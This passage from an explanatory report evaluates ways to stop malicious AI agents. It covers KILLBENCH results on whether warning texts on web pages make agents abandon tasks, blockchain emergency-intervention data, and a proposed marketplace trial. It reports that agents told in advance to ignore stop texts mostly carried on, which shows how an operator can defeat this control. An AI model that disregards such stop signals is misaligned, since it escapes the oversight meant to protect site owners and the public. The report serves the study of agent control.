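None of the texts reliably separated malicious agents from harmless ones. Text A stopped more malicious tasks than any other text but made almost every harmless task fail. Text B stopped nearly as many malicious tasks and fewer harmless ones, but it still prevented about 72% of the harmless tasks that would otherwise have succeeded.

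A text on a public page affects every agent that reads it, including agents that no one has reported. If only one visit in 1,000 is malicious, even text B is justified only if a malicious task does more than 1,100 times as much harm as the loss of a harmless one. Lee and colleagues suggest placing such texts only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads, where a larger share of visits is probably malicious.

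The success rate also varied widely between agents. In the best case, a text stopped 98.11% of the malicious tasks that an image-processing agent running on Grok-4.3 had not already refused. When the researchers told agents in advance to ignore stop texts, text B stopped only 16.4% on average. Dishonest operators can easily give such an instruction, so the method is weakest against the people it is most needed for.

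Some of the agents that stopped after reading a text would probably have stopped anyway. With no text, GPT-5.2 completed only 37.8% of the malicious tasks and refused or abandoned the rest. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, tested harmless tasks on a single model, and did not check whether completed malicious tasks would have caused real harm. The agents always received the text, but a real agent might never open the page or might skip that part of it.

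KILLBENCH measures whether agents obey, so its results can't be used to predict the error rate of a procedure in which an executor cuts off an agent's access. They do show why the executor's control matters. A cloud host can disconnect one reported agent without disturbing the others, whether or not that agent cooperates.

### Why blockchain error rates don't carry over

Ethereum's count of 573 slashed validators can't provide a measured rate to replace the invented 2% of true reports, because it includes only cases with valid proof of double-signing. It doesn't show how many people made unfounded accusations or how a panel would have judged a complaint about motives.

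Elem and Talmon's data contain hardly any false stops, because the dataset starts from known attacks. Someone used an emergency power in 130 of the 601 suitable cases, and the detailed comparison uses 52 cases that Elem and Talmon chose for their good records. Interventions with good records may also have been better organised than the others.

In those 52 cases, small groups with direct control took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an attack, and appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes. Decisions by vote took days or weeks. A 2022 survey of attacks on blockchain-based financial services, also called *SoK*, found much slower reactions. Of 183 victims, 87 could pause their systems, but only 51 of those did so within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour. Emergency teams may have improved since, but the newer figures also count from the first credible alert. They exclude the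 time before anyone notices an attack, which was six days in the 2022 Ronin network theft.

Success rates are just as hard to transfer. Elem and Talmon report 38.0% for small groups, 54.4% for councils and 87.8% for votes, although votes are by far the slowest. The figure for votes comes from only five cases, several of which involved recovering money that someone else had already frozen. A vote can return stolen tokens weeks later, but it can't undo the disclosure of private emails or the suppliers' wasted delivery.

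Missed violations are also easier to count on a blockchain than false stops, because the money is visibly gone. Nobody noticed the false tip to the Philadelphia police for 72 days, and there may be similar cases still undiscovered. Error rates depend on the rules too, since changing the bond, the reward or the panel would change who files reports. A rate from one marketplace might therefore not hold on another.

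A trial with AI agents could measure the inputs to the cost rule. The marketplace would record what each hold cost and have independent experts examine a random sample of all reports, including those it had ignored or rejected. If a small trial found 2 true reports among 100, the real share could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.2% and 7%, so the marketplace couldn't tell whether it was above or below the 3.8% threshold. With 20 among 1,000, the range would narrow to between 1.2% and 3.1%, which is below the threshold, and the marketplace would know that it should not stop an agent on every report.
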